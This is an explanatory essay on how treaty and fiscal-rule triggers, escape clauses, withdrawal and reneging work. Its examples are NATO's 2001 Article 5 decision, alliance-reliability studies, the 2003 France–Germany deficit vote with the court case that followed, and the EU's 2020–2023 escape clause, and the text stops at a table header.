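# Escape clauses and reneging when pre-agreed treaty or fiscal triggers fire

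## What can happen when an agreed trigger fires

Governments often promise, in a treaty or a budget rule, to do something only if a stated event happens. In Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, the members of the NATO military alliance agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, agreed that Article 5 would cover the attack if it proved to have come from abroad (NATO 2001). On 2 October, Frank Taylor, the US ambassador for counter-terrorism, briefed the Council on the investigation. Lord Robertson, the alliance's secretary general, then told a press conference that Al-Qaida had directed the attack from abroad and that Article 5 applied (NATO 2001).

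A trigger is an event or a measured value, named in advance, that brings an obligation into force. In 2001 the trigger was an armed attack from abroad; in the European Union's budget rules it is a deficit above 3% of GDP. The triggered obligation is what a party has promised to do once the trigger fires. The two are worth reading separately, because a clear trigger can come with a very loose obligation. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, points out that almost all of the United States' bilateral defence treaties oblige each side only to act against the common danger in line with its own constitutional processes. The texts do not specify how soon, in what way or on what scale.

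Many agreements also contain ways out. An escape clause lets a party set an obligation aside for a time, on stated conditions, while remaining in the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, note that a country that uses the clause properly has neither violated the agreement nor ended it. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave altogether, usually after a notice period. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer distinguishes the two by membership. A state that uses an escape clause is still a party and its partners expect it to resume its obligations, whereas a state that withdraws has no further duties once its exit takes effect. If the treaty has only two parties, one withdrawal ends it for both. In Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), a commentator on Helfer's chapter had never been happy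 with the word "escape" for what is only temporary relief.

Reneging means not doing what one promised, after the trigger has fired, without a ground that the agreement allows. It can look like a lawful escape. Two governments may suspend the same civil liberties, one under an emergency clause whose conditions it meets and the other with no legal basis, and only the text and the facts of the emergency distinguish them. Helfer's table of the ways in which states loosen treaties classes amendment as a formal step that the parties take together, and noncompliance as informal and the work of one state. Between them the table lists "interpretation through conduct", in which the parties jointly start to behave as if the words meant something else but leave the text unchanged. Some scholars whom Helfer cites regard noncompliance itself as a safety valve. That may be a fair description of what sometimes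 happens, but a state that breaks a rule has not sought its partners' agreement, and they have no way of knowing whether it intends to return to compliance.

### Six outcomes

Suppose several countries share a fishery and agree that each will halve its catch if the stock falls below a stated level. When the stock falls below that level, one of six things will happen, or a mixture of them, since the countries may respond differently.

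| Outcome | What the parties do | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Honoured | They carry out the obligation. | Every fleet halves its catch. |
| Excused | A party uses an escape clause within its terms. | One country proves hardship, as the clause demands, and fishes on for a season. |
| Rewritten | The parties change the trigger or the obligation by agreement. | They amend the treaty and set the danger level lower. |
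| Blocked | The body that has to act does not act. | The fisheries commission cannot agree that the survey is sound, and adjourns. |
| Exited | A party leaves under the withdrawal clause. | One country gives notice, keeps to the lower catch until the notice runs out, then fishes as it likes. |
| Breached | A party reneges. | One country stays in, invokes nothing and catches as much as before. |

The blocked case is the easiest to overlook, and Helfer's typology, which he calls simplified, omits it. No country has broken its promise to halve the catch, because that promise never came into force, but this has not helped the fish. If the NATO allies had failed to agree in October 2001 on where the attack came from, Article 5 would have been blocked in the same way.

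A state breaches a treaty if it stops complying before its withdrawal notice has run out. Some treaties also delay withdrawal when it would do the most harm. Helfer notes that under the Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the conflict is over. Some states have openly left treaties because an obligation had become burdensome. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights treaties after international bodies interpreted them in a way that effectively abolished the death penalty there.

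Someone first has to establish whether the trigger fired. The United States had limited its obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, to cases of communist aggression. Storm explains that it therefore owed Pakistan, a fellow member, nothing under that treaty when India attacked in 1971. But the United States also had a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan, which Storm reads as a commitment to its defence in the same war. Whether the United States broke its commitments therefore depends on which agreement is applied. The 1969 Football War between El Salvador and Honduras was harder to settle, because the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

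### Why parties write triggers, and why they add escapes

A trigger lets negotiators agree today on what each party will do if the fish stock collapses, without knowing whether it will. Agreement is easier while nobody knows whose fleet would suffer most. Negotiators also want to bind themselves in the future. A government that signs a deficit limit knows that some future finance minister, possibly its own, will face an election and want to spend. A written promise makes giving in more damaging. Storm reports that scholars of alliances generally assume that a formal treaty somewhat reduces its members' autonomy and harms their reputation if they fail to comply, and that these consequences make the promise believable.

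Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause can keep an agreement from collapsing. Leaders know what political pressure they face now, but not what pressure they or their partners will face later. In the model, trade between two countries is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each side gains by raising its barriers whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both do so. Fear of retaliation keeps them cooperating. But a shock, such as a sudden fall in import prices or a shift in party politics, can leave a government unable to keep an agreement it would rather have kept. If the other side retaliates in full, the agreement collapses although both still wanted it. An escape clause lets the government break the rule briefly, accept a penalty and return to the agreement. Its partner tolerates this because it may need the same relief one day.

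The clause also helps get the agreement signed. Rosendorff and Milner draw on the political scientist James Fearon's argument that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the harder each side bargains over its terms, since it will have to live with them. An escape clause lowers the stakes of that first bargain. Rosendorff and Milner claim that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without one. They acknowledge that not all international agreements have one, and that the US–Soviet arms control agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks did not.

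Helfer argues that escape clauses permit deviation just when compliance matters most, and that a state has less reason to invest in complying if it expects its partners to deviate. If parties can use an escape clause when the conditions it was written for are absent, it has become a loophole. If the clause is too hard to use, some states will not sign, and others will sign and then violate. Rosendorff and Milner's answer is to impose a burden for each use that is neither trivial nor prohibitive. States also seem to want some limits on exit. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), they are more likely to sign environmental treaties whose withdrawal clauses have relatively long notice periods and resemble clauses they have accepted before. Long notice periods may appeal to a state partly because they bind its partners too.

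### Four questions to put to any trigger

How a trigger works in practice depends mostly on who decides that it has fired, what happens if nobody decides, what a party loses by escaping, and when the escape ends.

In 2001 the allies decided together, on evidence that the United States supplied. Other agreements leave the judgement to the state with the most to gain from it. Helfer's example is arms control treaties, which are unusual in requiring a state to explain why it is withdrawing. The explanation can embarrass a government, but these treaties generally let the withdrawing state judge whether its own reasons meet the test, and no one can overrule that judgement.

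Most drafters give less thought to what happens if no one makes a decision. Under Article 5, nothing would have followed if the Council had never reached a finding. Rules can also let a change take effect without a decision. In the International Labour Organization and the International Maritime Organization, a state that ratifies certain newer conventions leaves the older ones on the same subject, in some cases automatically, with no meeting at which anyone could block it.

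A state that uses an escape clause may have to compensate those it harms, or make disclosures to a monitoring body that may then ask unwelcome questions. By contrast, Helfer writes that most withdrawal clauses require no justification: a state sends a letter of two or three paragraphs and waits, usually for six or twelve months. A government under pressure will weigh an escape that requires proof and compensation against withdrawal. Withdrawal also forfeits the treaty's other benefits, so it is a small sacrifice only for a state that no longer values them.

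The best evidence on when escapes end comes from human rights treaties, many of which let governments suspend some rights in a national emergency. Lawyers have long feared that such emergencies would never end, and Helfer reviews a study of emergencies between 1976 and 2007 that partly supports this fear. The states most likely to use these clauses were stable democracies with strong courts, and they generally told the other parties which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak and voters could not easily remove their leaders, governments that used the clause tended to give no such information and to keep the suspension going for several years in a row. A second study found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, while democracies did not. Helfer concludes that these clauses seem to matter least where people need them most. An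 end date is much more useful where domestic courts or voters can hold the government to it.

### Why honoured obligations are hard to count

Researchers have counted how often states do what they promised once a trigger has fired. Most of these counts cover military alliances, and two problems make any such count hard to take at face value.

If an alliance deters every attack, its trigger never fires, so its success doesn't appear in data on whether allies keep their promises. Storm re-examines a count by the political scientists Berkemeier and Fuhrmann of wars between states that should have brought a defence treaty into play. By their definition, only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were ever tested, compared with 53% between 1816 and 1944. Five of 19 American defence alliances were tested. Several scholars also argue that aggressors target alliances that look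 weak. If so, the tested alliances are unrepresentative, and the share of promises kept among them understates how reliable alliances are in general. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's definition also excludes the attacks of September 2001, because the attacker was not a state, and so misses the only time NATO had activated Article 5 when Storm's study was written.

The other difficulty is that states sign treaties they expect to keep, which raises the compliance rate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival one that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But orchestras with less time to practise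 choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, so a high compliance rate may mean only that the treaties asked for little beyond what the signatories would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues use an invented example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to keep both sides to a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37%. The figures depend entirely on the assumptions, but the pattern explains why states that lack strong enforcement would make only modest promises and then keep them.

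In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether states comply because the legal commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not refute constraint. They also objected to the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's estimates. Their logic is right, but the percentage of promises kept is not enough on its own to separate the two effects.

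Reading the treaties more carefully solves part of the problem. Early counts made alliances look very unreliable, but *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found them more reliable after checking whether each treaty's own conditions had been met. This check cannot account for wars that deterrence prevented, or for more demanding treaties that nobody signed. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) started instead from the idea that leaders choose which promises to make. If they form alliances they expect to honour, violations should occur when something has changed since they signed, or when a state has little to lose by reneging. Data for 1816 to 1944 showed both patterns. Changes in a state's power or policymaking process strongly predicted broken promises, and major powers and non-democracies were more likely than other states to break them.

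## France and Germany, 2003: the ministers who would not apply the deficit rule

Major powers caused the best-known failure of the European Union's budget rules, as they have many broken alliance promises. In 2003 France and Germany, the two largest economies using the euro, both ran deficits above the limit of 3% of GDP. Germany had been the main advocate of the rules in the 1990s. On 25 November the EU's finance ministers voted on taking the last step before sanctions, but too few were in favour.

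### The limits and the procedure

The EU's treaty obliged member states to avoid excessive government deficits, and a protocol set limits of 3% of GDP for the annual deficit and 60% of GDP for government debt. The reason, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005), is that markets put less pressure on a government that shares a currency, so it can borrow heavily and leave its partners to bear part of the cost. There was also a fear that governments would relax fiscal discipline once they had qualified for the euro. In 1997 member states therefore added the Stability and Growth Pact, which consists of two regulations and a political resolution and sets deadlines for the treaty's excessive deficit procedure.

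The debt limit mattered much less than the deficit limit. A government could owe more than 60% of GDP as long as its debt was falling towards the limit fast enough, and the 1997 regulation on enforcement dealt only with deficits. A deficit above 3% of GDP was also not counted as excessive if it was temporary, close to 3% and due to something exceptional, such as a fall in GDP of between 0.75% and 2%.

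The excessive deficit procedure is the EU's step-by-step process for acting against a member state that exceeds the limits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes proposals, and the Council, made up for this purpose of the member states' finance ministers, votes on them. The table gives the steps under Article 104 of the treaty, as the European Court of Justice set them out in *Commission v Council* (2004). In 2003 the EU had 15 members, 12 of which used the euro.

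| Step | Who proposes | Who votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a deficit above 3% | The Commission writes it; a committee of officials comments | Nobody | None |
| Decision that an excessive deficit exists | Commission | All 15 states, including the one concerned | Qualified majority |
| Recommendation to correct it | Commission | The other 14 states | Two-thirds of weighted votes |
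| Finding that the state has taken no effective action | Commission | The other 14 states | Two-thirds of weighted votes |
| Notice to take measures by a deadline | Commission | The other euro states | Two-thirds of weighted votes |
| Sanctions | Commission | The other euro states | Two-thirds of weighted votes |

Larger states had more votes, from ten for Germany or Italy to two for Luxembourg. On paper the timetable was tight. A state had at most four months to act on a recommendation, and normally had to correct the deficit in the year after the Council identified it. If the Council found that the state had not acted, it was to give notice within a month and impose sanctions within two months of the notice. The sanction would start as a deposit that earned no interest and become a fine if the deficit persisted for two more years. The Independent's *France and Germany escape fines for breaking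 euro rules* put the maximum at 0.5% of GDP.

The treaty was less strict than the timetable. Under Article 104 the Council "may" give notice and "may" impose sanctions. In the 1997 resolution, heads of government invited the Council always to impose sanctions on a euro state that ignored it, and always to give written reasons for not acting on a Commission recommendation, but this was only a political commitment. Article 104 also barred the Commission from suing a state over its deficit. Each step therefore needed a new vote in favour, and a state lost its vote only in its own case.

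### From the first warning to November 2003

The Commission opened the German case on 19 November 2002. On 21 January 2003 the Council decided that Germany had an excessive deficit and gave it until 21 May to take measures. According to Agence Europe's *Launch of procedures against France ad Germany on public deficits* (2003), these were supposed to cut the deficit to 2.75% of GDP that year. Also on 21 January, the ministers sent France an early warning, because they put its 2002 deficit at 2.8% and thought it might pass 3% in 2003. Germany gave way, but Francis Mer, the French finance minister, abstained and compared France to a cyclist who climbs more slowly than the rest of the team but still means to reach the summit.

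France had already exceeded the limit in 2002, with a deficit that turned out to be 3.1%, according to the Council of the European Union's *2537th Council meeting* (2003). The Commission opened a procedure on 2 April and concluded that the exception did not apply, because the excess was not temporary and was not caused by an unusual event or a severe downturn. The Council agreed on 3 June and recommended that France end the excessive deficit by 2004 at the latest and take the necessary measures by 3 October.

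The Netherlands and Denmark voted against that recommendation (Agence Europe, *France to improve budgetary situation as of 2003*, 2003). Gerrit Zalm, the Dutch finance minister, thought it was too lenient on France. In a statement carried by vLex, he pointed out that Portugal had cut its structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) by 1.5% of GDP in one year.

In May the Commission judged that Germany had adopted savings worth about 1% of GDP, as the Council had asked, and took the case no further at that point. Growth then stalled, and both countries ended 2003 with deficits of about 4% of GDP.

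On 8 October, five days after the French deadline, the Commission proposed that the Council find France had taken no effective action. On 21 October it proposed a notice requiring France to cut its structural deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004 and bring its overall deficit below 3% by 2005. This proposal already gave France an extra year to get below 3%.

The ministers were due to vote on 4 November but postponed the vote until the 25th. The Netherlands, Austria and Finland objected, according to Agence Europe's *Postponement until 25 November of decision on French excessive deficit* (2003). Mer had promised further savings, and Gordon Brown, the British finance minister, told Parliament in a written answer that France had committed itself to a deficit below 3% in 2005 (Hansard, 2003). A French official quoted in *Zalm laakt passieve houding Commissie inzake budgettekort Frankrijk*, a report from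 the same week, said Mer still called the Commission's demands "untenable".

On 18 November the Commission decided that Germany's measures were inadequate after all and made matching proposals, with the same 2005 deadline and a structural cut of 0.8% of GDP in 2004. According to the European Commission (2003), it acted then partly because the German authorities had publicly confirmed that their 2004 deficit would exceed 3%.

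### The votes of 25 November

Some ministers would have preferred not to vote on the Commission's proposals. Dutzler and Hable report that the votes took place only because the Commission insisted and a majority of states supported it. All four proposals, two for each country, failed. The ministers then adopted "conclusions" on each country, a type of text that Article 104 does not provide for.

The Council of the European Union's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), the Danish text of its press release, lists the states in favour in each vote. *Voorbereiding eurogroep* (Thomas and Todd, 2003), a Commission press briefing, gives the voting weights. The voting pattern was the same for France and Germany.

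| States | Votes | No effective action | Notice | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Greece | 10 | For | For | For |
| Spain, Netherlands, Austria, Finland | 20 | For | For | Against |
| Denmark, Sweden | 7 | For | No vote | No vote |
| Germany (on France) or France (on Germany) | 10 | Not for | Not for | For |
| Italy, Portugal, Ireland, Luxembourg | 20 | Not for | Not for | For |
| United Kingdom | 10 | Not for | No vote | No vote |
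| **Votes in favour** | | 37 of 77 | 30 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| **Votes needed** | | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Germany could vote on the French case and France on the German one, and Dutzler and Hable regard this mutual backing as essential to the result. The vote count supports their view for the conclusions, which received exactly the 40 votes required. Without Germany's ten votes, the conclusions on France would have had 30 out of 50, short of two-thirds.

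If neither France nor Germany had voted in either case, the notices proposed by the Commission would still have won only 30 votes out of 50. Portugal, which was also under an excessive deficit procedure, held five of those 50 votes. If it had sat out as well, 30 votes out of 45 would have been exactly enough. A rule barring every state under the procedure from voting might therefore have carried the notices, assuming no other state changed sides. Even then, the proposed finding that the two countries had taken no effective action would have failed, with 37 votes out of 62 when it needed 42.

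In the conclusions, the ministers noted that each country had publicly committed to a deficit below 3% by 2005. They recommended that France cut its structural deficit by 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.6%, with further cuts in 2005, and that both put any unexpected revenue towards their debts. They agreed to hold the procedures "in abeyance for the time being", and said they were ready to give notice if either country failed to keep its commitments. All fifteen states then adopted a text reaffirming their support for the Pact.

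The Commission and the ministers wanted the same deadline, and the cuts they wanted for 2004 differed by only 0.2% of GDP. They differed much more on the legal form, because a notice would have been binding and sanctions were the only step after it.

### Were the ministers entitled to refuse?

The ministers argued first that the economy had changed. In the spring of 2003 the Commission had expected the French economy to grow by 1.1% that year and 2.3% the next. By the autumn it expected 0.1% and 1.7%. For Germany the forecasts fell from 0.4% and 2.0% to 0.0% and 1.6%. In the conclusions, the ministers put Germany's lost growth over the two years at almost 2 percentage points, but the forecasts they quoted differ by only 0.8. Growth was still weaker than they had assumed when they set the original deadlines, and the Commission did not dispute before the Court that there was an economic case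 for more time. Neither country's GDP had fallen enough to exempt its deficit.

They also argued that Article 104 left them free to decide, because "may" does not mean "must" and a Council that had to adopt whatever the Commission sent would have had no purpose. They would have preferred to issue a new recommendation with a later deadline, but only the Commission could propose one, and it had not. The Council later told the Court that saying nothing would have damaged the Pact's credibility and left businesses and currency markets uncertain. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, told the Financial Times that the outcome was a sensible compromise between cutting the budget and supporting the recovery (cited in Davies 2003).

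This defence is weak because the ministers had a lawful way to soften the terms. The Court later confirmed that they could amend a proposed notice, including its measures and timetable, by the majority needed to adopt it. They could have written the smaller cuts into a notice and adopted it with the 40 votes that carried the conclusions, since the voting rule was the same. The Commission made much the same point in court. Dutzler and Hable conclude that the prospect of sanctions, which the EU had never imposed under the Pact, mattered more to the ministers than any disagreement about the cuts.

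The European Central Bank objected the same day. In its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, it warned of "serious dangers" to the credibility of the rules and to confidence in public finances across the euro area. It had already thought that the Commission's proposals, with the extra year, stretched the rules to the limit. Jürgen Stark, the vice-president of the German central bank, called the decision a hard blow to the foundations of monetary union. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, was outraged that Germany had disregarded a pact it had helped to push through.

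Zalm complained that France and Germany were "shifting part of the burden of their excessive deficits to our economy", the Mail & Guardian reported. Opponents also worried about the example this set for the ten countries due to join the EU in 2004, which were pushing through unpopular reforms to qualify for the euro. Zalm's claim would need figures on interest rates or spending to support it, and the markets barely reacted to the vote. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer, because Portugal had made deep cuts under the same rules and no finance minister had shown that Portugal could bear them better than France.

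### Case C-27/04

On 13 January 2004 the Commission decided to take the Council to the European Court of Justice (Agence Europe, 2004). It asked the Court to annul both the Council's refusal to adopt the Commission's proposals and the Council's conclusions. The full Court fast-tracked the case and ruled on 13 July 2004.

The Commission lost its challenge to the ministers' refusal. The European Court of Justice reasoned that a decision under Article 104 exists only if enough states vote for it, so a failed vote left nothing for a court to annul. No rule of EU law treated the ministers' failure to act by a deadline as a decision. The deadlines were meant to speed the ministers up, and they could still act after missing one. The Court accepted that a procedure might stop because the ministers could not find a majority.

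The Commission could instead have brought an action for failure to act. It would first have had to formally call on the Council to act, which it had not done, and the Council would have needed to have a duty to act. The judges expressly declined to say whether the ministers could ever be obliged to give notice. Dutzler and Hable find it hard to understand why the Commission did not bring such a claim as a fallback, although the word "may" in Article 104 made its prospects uncertain.

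The Commission largely won on the conclusions. The Council had described them as a political statement with no legal effect, but the Court disagreed and annulled the parts that suspended the procedures and changed the earlier recommendations. Under the 1997 regulation, the Council could suspend a procedure only if the country was complying with what the Council had asked. The ministers had instead tied the suspension to promises that France and Germany had made on their own initiative. They had also moved the deadline from 2004 to 2005 without a Commission proposal.

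The voting had also been irregular. Only euro states voted on the conclusions, whereas all members except the one concerned should vote on a recommendation. This mattered because under the correct rule the seven supporters would have had 40 votes out of 77 and needed 52. Even with Britain's ten votes, they would have needed Denmark or Sweden, and both had sided with the Commission earlier that day.

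The Court annulled the text recording France and Germany's commitments but left standing the ministers' refusal to act against them. If the ministers had only voted the proposals down, the Court would have had nothing to annul. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, reported that the Commission would make no new recommendations until the autumn and that the Council seemed free to ignore any it then made. Daniel Gros, who directed the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told VOA that the Council still had the final say on fines but could no longer choose its own procedure.

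The trigger had indisputably fired, since the Council itself had declared both deficits excessive. The case counts first as blocked, because the ministers would not take the next step, and then as rewritten, because they substituted a later deadline and softer terms. It does not count as excused, as the exception for unusual events did not fit the facts and nobody claimed that it did. France and Germany were also in breach of their own duty to avoid excessive deficits, and the block protected them from the consequences. The later deadline survived the judgment, since the Commission accepted 2005 as the working deadline in December 2004 and the ministers agreed the following month.

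### What happened to the deficits, and to the rules

France reported a deficit of 2.9% of GDP for 2005, narrowly keeping its promise, though later revisions of the statistics put that year's deficit back above 3%. The Council closed the French case in January 2007. Germany missed the 2005 deadline. In March 2006 the Council gave it notice, the step that the ministers had refused to take in 2003, and set a new deadline of 2007. Growth had picked up by then, and the German deficit fell below 2% in 2006. The Council closed the German case in June 2007.

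Governments had meanwhile reformed the Pact, agreeing the changes in March 2005 and enacting them that June. A severe downturn had previously required a substantial fall in GDP, but now any year of negative growth or a long spell of very weak growth could count. States had six months instead of four to act on a recommendation, and the full procedure leading to sanctions grew from ten months to sixteen. The Council could now issue a revised recommendation with a later deadline if a state had taken effective action and then met unexpected economic trouble, though it still needed a Commission proposal to do so. With that power and a willing Commission, the ministers could have lawfully reached most of the 2003 outcome.

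After the euro area's debt crisis began, the EU made sanctions harder for ministers to block. Legislation that came into force in December 2011 introduced reverse majority voting for sanctions on euro states. A sanction proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Previously, the Commission had needed a two-thirds majority in favour.

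In 2003 the notice to France won half the votes, too few to adopt it. Under a reversed rule it would have passed, because its opponents could not have mustered two-thirds against it. But the 2011 legislation reversed the vote only on sanctions. The Council still needs an ordinary qualified majority to find that a state has taken no effective action, and without that finding the Commission cannot propose a fine. Most EU governments partly closed this gap in a separate treaty signed in 2012, in which the euro states promised to support the Commission's proposals in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them was opposed.

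Spain and Portugal were the first serious test of the 2011 rules. In July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action to correct its deficit, which should have led to a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission proposed cancelling the fines, and the Council let the proposal through. Reverse voting had taken away the ministers' easiest way to block a fine, but the Commission could still propose cancelling it.

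As of 2025, no member state had paid a fine for running an excessive deficit. The EU has fined two states under the 2011 legislation, Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018, but both fines were for misreported regional finances, and each was less than €30 million.

### Did 2003 teach other governments to overspend?

Critics of the 2003 decision often blame it for the indiscipline that followed, and sometimes for the debt crisis. They argue that if the two largest states escape the rule, smaller ones will expect to escape it too. The ECB made a similar prediction when it warned about credibility.

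The timing fits poorly with the idea that the votes of November 2003 taught governments the rules were weak. Ministers had already been lenient before 2003. Germany and Portugal both avoided an early warning at the start of 2002, as Mer reminded his colleagues when France received one. In 2004 Greece, which had voted to give France and Germany notice, admitted that its deficit had exceeded 3% in every year since 1997, so its breaches began years before the votes. Investors do not seem to have learned much from the votes either. Davies found the markets largely unmoved, and cited a suggestion in the Financial Times that many economists had always thought the Pact a paper tiger.

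The euro area's combined deficit also fell after the vote, from about 3% of GDP in 2003 to under 1% in 2007. Much of the fall came from the economic boom, so it is weak evidence that the rules still worked, but it does count against the claim that discipline collapsed. Spain and Ireland ran budget surpluses in the years before 2008, so stricter enforcement of the 3% limit would not have affected them. They needed rescue loans because their banks and property markets failed.

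The ministers' decision not to give notice in 2003 may have had some effect on what smaller states thought they could get away with, but a simple comparison of the years before and after cannot show this because too much else changed. It is much easier to support the narrower claim that the episode loosened the rules. Sixteen months after the vote, the same governments agreed to longer deadlines and a wider definition of a downturn, and gave their ministers a lawful way to postpone a deadline.

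## The EU's escape clauses from 2020 to 2026

The 2005 reform let ministers postpone a deadline for one country at a time. In 2011, while tightening sanctions, the EU also added the general escape clause, which loosens the budget rules for all members in a severe downturn. The same sentence of the law included an exception for a single country hit by events outside its control, the forerunner of today's national escape clause. The EU used the general clause from March 2020 until the end of 2023. Since July 2025, it has let 19 of its 27 members use the national clause.

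### What the 2011 text contained

The sentence is in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1175/2011* (2011), as an exception to a rule meant to keep deficits well below 3% of GDP. Each country had a medium-term objective for its budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy. A euro country's objective could not be a deficit of more than 1% of GDP, and a country that had not reached its objective normally had to improve its balance by 0.5% of GDP a year. If it strayed far enough from that path, the Commission would warn it and the Council would recommend corrections.

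The exception applied in a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. Member states could then "be allowed temporarily to depart from the adjustment path", provided this did not endanger the medium-term sustainability of their finances. A single country qualified if an unusual event outside its control had a major impact on its budget.

The general clause's wording left unclear whether the Commission or the ministers had the power to grant permission. It used the word "temporarily" without setting an end date. It also had no definition of a severe downturn, although the Pact had one for judging a single country's deficit, which since 2005 had covered any year of negative growth. There was no test for when the normal rules should return. These gaps did not matter for more than eight years, because nobody used the clause.

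### Activation in 2020

The pandemic plainly met the condition, with EU output falling by about 6.5% in 2020. The Commission proposed activating the clause on 20 March 2020, and the finance ministers agreed in a joint statement three days later. According to the European Commission's *One year since the outbreak of COVID-19* (2021), governments took emergency measures worth close to 4% of GDP in 2020. Falling tax receipts and rising benefit payments added about as much support again, without any new decisions. The Commission estimated that government support reduced the fall in output by around 4.5 percentage points.

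The Commission held that activating the clause let governments depart from the Pact's budgetary requirements but did not suspend its procedures. In practice, the excessive deficit procedure still stopped for almost every member state. In May 2020 the Commission wrote the report that begins the procedure for every member state except Romania, which already had a case open. It then concluded that the situation was too uncertain to decide whether to open the cases. France and Germany had stalled the same procedure in 2003, but this time the halt had a legal basis and followed the Commission's own advice. The Council did not open another case until July 2024, when it opened seven.

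The European Fiscal Board (2020), an independent panel that advises the Commission on the budget rules, thought the pandemic had "fully justified" activating the clause. It also pointed out that many governments had failed to build up reserves in good years, which left some of them less able to absorb the shock. It was already asking for an early review of the conditions for ending it.

### An exit test, and what became of it

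In March 2021, the Commission proposed that the key criterion for ending the clause should be the return of EU output to its end-2019 level. It found other indicators less suitable. Estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce, were too uncertain after such an unusual shock. Growth rates in 2021 and 2022 would look high only because 2020 had been so bad. Unemployment figures understated the damage because governments were paying firms to keep staff on short hours. The Commission expected output to return to its end-2019 level by the middle of 2022, so it suggested keeping the clause for 2022 and ending it as of 2023.

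Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, told reporters that the clause would stay active in 2022 "but not in 2023", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission suggests continuing freeze of Stability and Growth Pact into 2022*. Paolo Gentiloni, the economy commissioner, said, "We don't have a set of rules on this matter," and called the paper an initial attempt to work out criteria. He also denied that the timing was connected to the coming elections in Germany and France.

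Output then recovered faster than the Commission had forecast, but the clause lasted a year longer than planned. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission gave new grounds for keeping it: the war, the jump in energy prices, disrupted supply chains and the resulting uncertainty.

| When | State of the economy | Planned end of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The Commission expects output to regain its end-2019 level by mid-2022 | End of 2022 |
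| Second half of 2021 | EU output regains that level | End of 2022 |
| May 2022 | War, high energy prices, uncertain outlook | End of 2023 |
| November 2022 | The Commission considers the severe downturn over | End of 2023 |
| March 2023 | Output is above its pre-pandemic level and the worst of the energy shock has passed | End of 2023 |

The clause therefore ended about two years after output had recovered. Some of that delay is reasonable, because governments budget by calendar year and most budgets for 2022 were already written by the time statisticians could confirm the recovery. The end of 2022, the date the Commission first announced, would have been a fair deadline, and by the Commission's own test the clause ran a year too long.

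The Commission extended the clause because of what might happen to the economy, although the legal condition was a severe downturn and the EU economy grew by about 3.5% in 2022. There is still a case for the extra year. The invasion was a real shock, and the Commission had expected a recession that winter. A return to the 2019 level of output was also an easy test to meet, because it ignored the growth the EU would have had without the pandemic.

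The clause was harder to justify in 2023. In November 2022 the Commission noted that the European economy was out of a period of severe downturn, as it recalled in *Fiscal policy guidance for 2024* (2023), yet it left the clause in force for another thirteen months. By the Commission's own account, the condition for using the clause was not met during that time, which makes it a loophole. The Commission could reply that governments had based their 2023 budgets on its May 2022 announcement that the clause would stay in force through 2023. That is a good reason for the Commission to keep its word, but also a reason not to fix the end date nineteen months ahead on the basis of a forecast.

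Governments spent heavily on energy support while the clause was in force. The Commission put the net cost at 1.2% of EU GDP in 2022, and judged that more than 70% of the money went to measures poorly targeted at the households and firms that needed help. Two-thirds of the measures distorted prices, which may have weakened the incentive to save energy. Some of this spending would have happened under the normal rules too, because governments did not want voters' heating bills to triple.

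### The Fiscal Board's objections and the 2024 reform

The Fiscal Board had criticised the handling of the clause before the war gave the Commission new grounds for extending it. In its annual report of November 2021, summarised in Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause*, the Board again accepted that activating the clause had been right. But it thought the renewal in spring 2021 and the planned ending both left too much room for political manoeuvre. As a result, the rules were effectively frozen, and elected politicians, national budget watchdogs and investors could not tell when or how they would return. Meanwhile, some governments had taken permanent decisions without explaining how they would pay for them.

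The Board wanted to reserve the clause for exceptional circumstances and to base decisions to activate or end it on an independent economic analysis. It also wanted the law to specify who activates, monitors and ends the clause, and how the normal rules return.

The EU replaced the 2011 text in April 2024 with Regulation 2024/1263. Instead of the old objective, each country now has a path for its net expenditure, which is roughly government spending excluding interest payments, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits and anything funded by new taxes. The Council limits the growth of this spending for four or five years. Each of the two escape clauses now has its own article.

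| | General escape clause (Article 25) | National escape clause (Article 26) |
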